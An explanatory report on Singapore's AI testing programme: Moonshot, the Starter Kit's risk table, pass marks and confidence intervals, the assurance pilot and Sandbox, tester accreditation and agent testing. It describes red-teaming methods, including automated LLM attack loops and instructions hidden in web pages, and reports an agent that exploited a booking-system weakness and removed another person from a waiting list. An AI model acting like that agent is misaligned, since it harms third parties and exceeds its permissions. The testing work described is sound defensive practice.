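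Most companies, though, build an application around somebody else's LLM, adding instructions, filters and often a search system that finds documents for the model to use. Each of these parts can fail. Suppose a hospital's chatbot searches the hospital's guidelines and retrieves an old page with the wrong dose of a drug. The model could summarise that page accurately and still give a dangerous answer, and no test of the model alone would find the problem.

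The AI Verify Foundation argued in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, its report on the 2025 pilot, that much AI testing still focused on the safety of models and neglected the reliability of whole applications. Most of the foundation's later products are meant to fill that gap.

### Project Moonshot

IMDA announced Moonshot on 31 May 2024 as an open beta, an unfinished version that anyone can try, according to PR Newswire's *Singapore Launches Project Moonshot* (2024). The toolkit runs benchmarks and helps with red teaming.

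Each benchmark needs an evaluator to mark the answers. For a true-or-false question, the evaluator can be a simple program. One example from the AI Verify Foundation is the statement that nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice and braised chicken, which is false (it's a Malay dish).

Longer answers are harder to mark. A program that looks for exact words would reject a correct paraphrase, so testers often use another LLM as the judge. This is quick, but the judge can be inconsistent or prefer longer answers. For MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, Moonshot uses LlamaGuard-2-8B as the judge. According to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), this model missed fewer unacceptable answers than the alternatives.

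AILuminate is in Moonshot because the foundation and MLCommons agreed in May 2024 to work on a common set of safety benchmarks. Moonshot first offered version 0.5 of MLCommons' safety benchmark, and IMDA listed version 1.0 of AILuminate as available by January 2026.

Benchmarks are good at checking for known problems but can easily miss rare ones. Detecting a failure that happens 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence, would take about 92,000 random prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that IMDA estimates in a footnote. With 10,000, there is only a 63% chance of seeing even one such failure. The correction strengthens IMDA's point that asking more and more questions is an impractical way to find rare failures.

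Red teaming is a more direct way to look for weaknesses, because testers can change their approach depending on the application's answers, often over a long conversation. They can also automate this by having one LLM write an attack, score the reply and rewrite the attack until it succeeds. OECD's *Project Moonshot* notes that Moonshot supports both manual and automated testing of this kind. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but the number of successful attacks is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would encounter one.

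It isn't clear whether or when Moonshot formally left beta. The AI Verify Foundation described it as "currently in beta" on an early page about the toolkit. The foundation now advertises Moonshot on its home page as integrated with the Starter Kit, without mentioning a beta, but there seems to be no dated announcement of a general release.

### The Starter Kit for LLM applications

The Starter Kit is IMDA's voluntary guide to choosing tests and interpreting the results. IMDA published a draft in May 2025 and version 1.0 in January 2026, after more than 60 companies commented. Its acknowledgements list three premier members (IBM, Resaro and Salesforce) among the companies that helped, but not Red Hat.

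An earlier version covered four risks, which AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* still lists. IMDA has since added biased decisions as a risk.

| Risk | What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | The application gives wrong or invented information | Compare its answers with correct ones or with its source documents |
| Biased decisions | It treats some groups unfairly | Compare results across groups, or change one detail, such as gender, and see if the decision changes |
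| Undesirable content | It produces harmful or illegal material, or breaks company policy | Try to get such material out of it, and check that it still answers harmless questions |
| Data leakage | It reveals sensitive information | Try to extract personal data or company secrets |
| Adversarial prompts | It obeys instructions designed to override its safeguards | Send such instructions directly, or hide them in a web page it will read |

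IMDA recommends three steps:

1. Identify the risks that matter for the application, and set a pass mark for each.
2. Test the application's answers, then its components, such as the filters and the search system.
3. Assess the results against the pass marks, and read through the failures.

Testing an application's components is worthwhile even when its answers look right. A chatbot might retrieve an irrelevant document and still answer correctly from the model's training data, but it could easily get the next question wrong. Reading the failures also matters, because an application that is right 99% of the time may still be unacceptable if the other 1% of answers are dangerous.

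As with AI Verify, there is no universal pass mark. IMDA advises companies to set their own before testing, which makes it harder to lower it after seeing the results. A company can still change the mark afterwards if it documents its reasons. For illegal content such as terrorist material, IMDA recommends allowing no failures on the benchmark. For other risks, a company might require its application to do at least as well as the staff it replaces. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, uses a default pass mark of 95% safe answers in Litmus, its testing service for government applications.

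### Why the number of prompts matters

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. With so few prompts, an application's score can be quite far from its true failure rate. IMDA therefore includes confidence intervals among the measures companies can use. If a test were repeated many times and a 95% confidence interval calculated each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true rate.

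Suppose an application gives unsafe answers to 8% of test prompts, and the company's pass mark allows at most 5%.

| Result | 95% confidence interval for the failure rate | Compared with the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 failures in 100 prompts | About 4% to 15% | Could be on either side |
| 80 failures in 1,000 prompts | About 6.5% to 10% | Clearly too high |

The application misses the pass mark in both tests. Its developer could reasonably blame bad luck for the result with 100 prompts, but that explanation is no longer plausible with 1,000.

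The extra prompts need to be new questions. IMDA discusses confidence intervals mainly for repeated runs of the same test, which are useful because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. But asking 100 questions ten times each isn't as good as asking 1,000 different questions once, since the 100 might be unusually easy or hard.

A perfect score doesn't rule out failures, because an application that fails on 3% of prompts still has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 prompts in a test. IMDA accepts that an application can pass its strictest tests and still produce illegal content in unusual cases.

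Companies also need suitable prompts, and in January 2026 Moonshot had only two of the ten benchmarks that IMDA recommended. Six were still in development, including IMDA's own five on Singapore and Southeast Asia. IMDA recommended none for bias or data leakage, because those tests depend too much on the application. The AI Verify Foundation now says Moonshot's benchmarks cover all five risks, so it may have added more benchmarks since then.

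### The pilot and the Sandbox

Some of the Starter Kit's advice comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the foundation and IMDA announced in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, and the tests ran in March and April. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and from 10 industries including banking and healthcare. Twelve of the 17 applications were for internal users, and five were for people outside the organisation.

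Most participants were interested in three kinds of risk: accuracy and robustness, rules specific to their use of AI, and harmful content. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. Most used test data designed for their application, and many added red teaming or simulations to find unusual failures. This slightly weakens the appeal of Moonshot, because its library of ready-made benchmarks is one of its main attractions, although users can also add their own tests.

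One participant was CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that helps people identify scams and false claims. Advai, a British testing firm, first tested it with public benchmarks, including 300 prompts from one and 100 from another. It then wrote 386 of its own attacks, using tricks such as role play and doctored content. IMDA concluded that the public benchmarks gave broad coverage but the custom attacks were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate.

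The AI Verify Foundation drew four practical lessons from the pilot:

- Decide which risks matter for the particular application, and test those.
- Expect to create test data, because nobody in the pilot had the right data ready.
- Test the steps inside the application as well as its final answers.
- Use LLMs as judges, but check their marking against human judgement.

These lessons about how to test are sensible, but they are weaker evidence of how safe AI applications are in general, because companies that volunteer for outside testing are probably more careful than most.

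In July 2025 the foundation and IMDA announced the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which continues to match projects with testing firms. New projects have to add to what the two bodies already know, for instance by testing an AI agent or a system from an industry that was not in the pilot (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). Introductions are free, but the testing firms may charge for their work.

Unlike many regulatory sandboxes, the Sandbox does not let companies try out products under relaxed rules. Singapore's regulators can observe a project if the participant agrees, but the AI Verify Foundation does not expect them to provide "regulatory certainty", meaning an assurance that the application complies with their rules. The central bank could therefore still object to a bank's chatbot that did well in the Sandbox.

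By May 2026 the Sandbox had reached 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The latest group had 13, so the total probably includes the pilot's 17. Those 13 included a chatbot that gives clinical guidance to junior doctors at Changi General Hospital and another that offers children early emotional support.

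### Accrediting the testers

Participants in the pilot had asked for a way to accredit testing firms. Josephine Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026, and EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) said the programme would launch by the third quarter.

On 14 October, Ng Cher Pong, now IMDA's chief executive, named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) presented the programme as new that day, but the foundation must have started assessing firms earlier. The programme's exact opening date doesn't seem to be public.

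The foundation checks whether a firm can competently perform the tests it sells, using guidelines such as the Starter Kit. It also looks at the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and expects it to commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm must reapply. Accreditation covers particular kinds of testing, so a firm that is good at testing chatbots isn't automatically accredited for other kinds.

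Accreditation applies to the testing firm, and the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that the foundation does not guarantee the safety of any AI system. An accredited firm's assessment covers only the agreed tests at the time the firm runs them. It excludes later changes, ongoing monitoring and problems caused by connecting the system to other companies' software. If a company switches to a different LLM after the test, the old results may no longer apply. IMDA advises companies to re-test after such a change, but the advice is voluntary.

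Resaro's accreditation raises a possible conflict of interest, because Resaro also has a vote on the Governing Committee. There is no sign that the committee chooses which firms to accredit, or that Resaro got special treatment. But in its description of the programme, the foundation doesn't explain how it handles applications from its premier members.

### Testing AI agents

AI agents can use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision, so testing only the final result can miss serious problems. At the October event, Ng gave the example of an agent asked to book a gym class in Australia. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list.

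IMDA launched its Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems at the same event, which the foundation organised with SGTech, a trade association. According to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026), IMDA consulted more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. IMDA also drew on the Sandbox and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

The guide has four steps. Here is how they might apply to the gym agent:

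1. **Identify the risks.** The agent might change other customers' bookings.
2. **Design the tests.** The developer gives it a full class in a copy of the booking system that contains a weakness.
3. **Analyse the results and logs.** The developer checks which tools the agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions.
4. **Keep monitoring and re-testing.** The developer watches for similar behaviour after release and repeats the tests when the agent changes.

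The logs are the most important addition. A test of the outcome alone would pass an agent that got the user into the class, even if it had interfered with somebody else's booking, but the interference would be recorded in the logs. Monitoring also covers a period that tester accreditation leaves out, although here the company has to do the monitoring itself.

### International standards

The foundation has mapped its work to existing US and international standards, and in April 2026 Singapore proposed a new international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. According to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the proposal builds on AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the Sandbox. If other countries adopt the standard, it could spread the foundation's methods much further than its own software has.

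### Who uses the tools, and do they make AI safer?

The foundation began with about 60 members and had more than 200 by January 2026. This growth is good evidence of interest in the foundation but weak evidence that people use its tools, since a company can join without running a test. Some members have specific plans. Amdocs, a software company, told the foundation that it would include the AI Verify toolkit in its services. Many other members' statements are about shared values.

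There is less evidence about Moonshot's users. The OECD lists it in a catalogue of AI tools, but nobody has submitted an example of its use there. Companies have little reason to submit one, so this doesn't mean nobody uses it. The 30 applications in the Sandbox are better evidence that companies will accept outside testing, though participants didn't have to use the foundation's software.

It is unclear whether any of this made AI safer. The tests may well have led companies to fix problems, but the foundation and IMDA have mostly published methods and lessons, without failure rates from before and after the fixes. A fall from 80 failures per 1,000 prompts to 30, for example, would be strong evidence of improvement, provided the second test used new prompts. Otherwise, the company might have fixed only the failures it had already seen. The Sandbox would be a good place to collect these figures,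 since independent firms already do the testing there.
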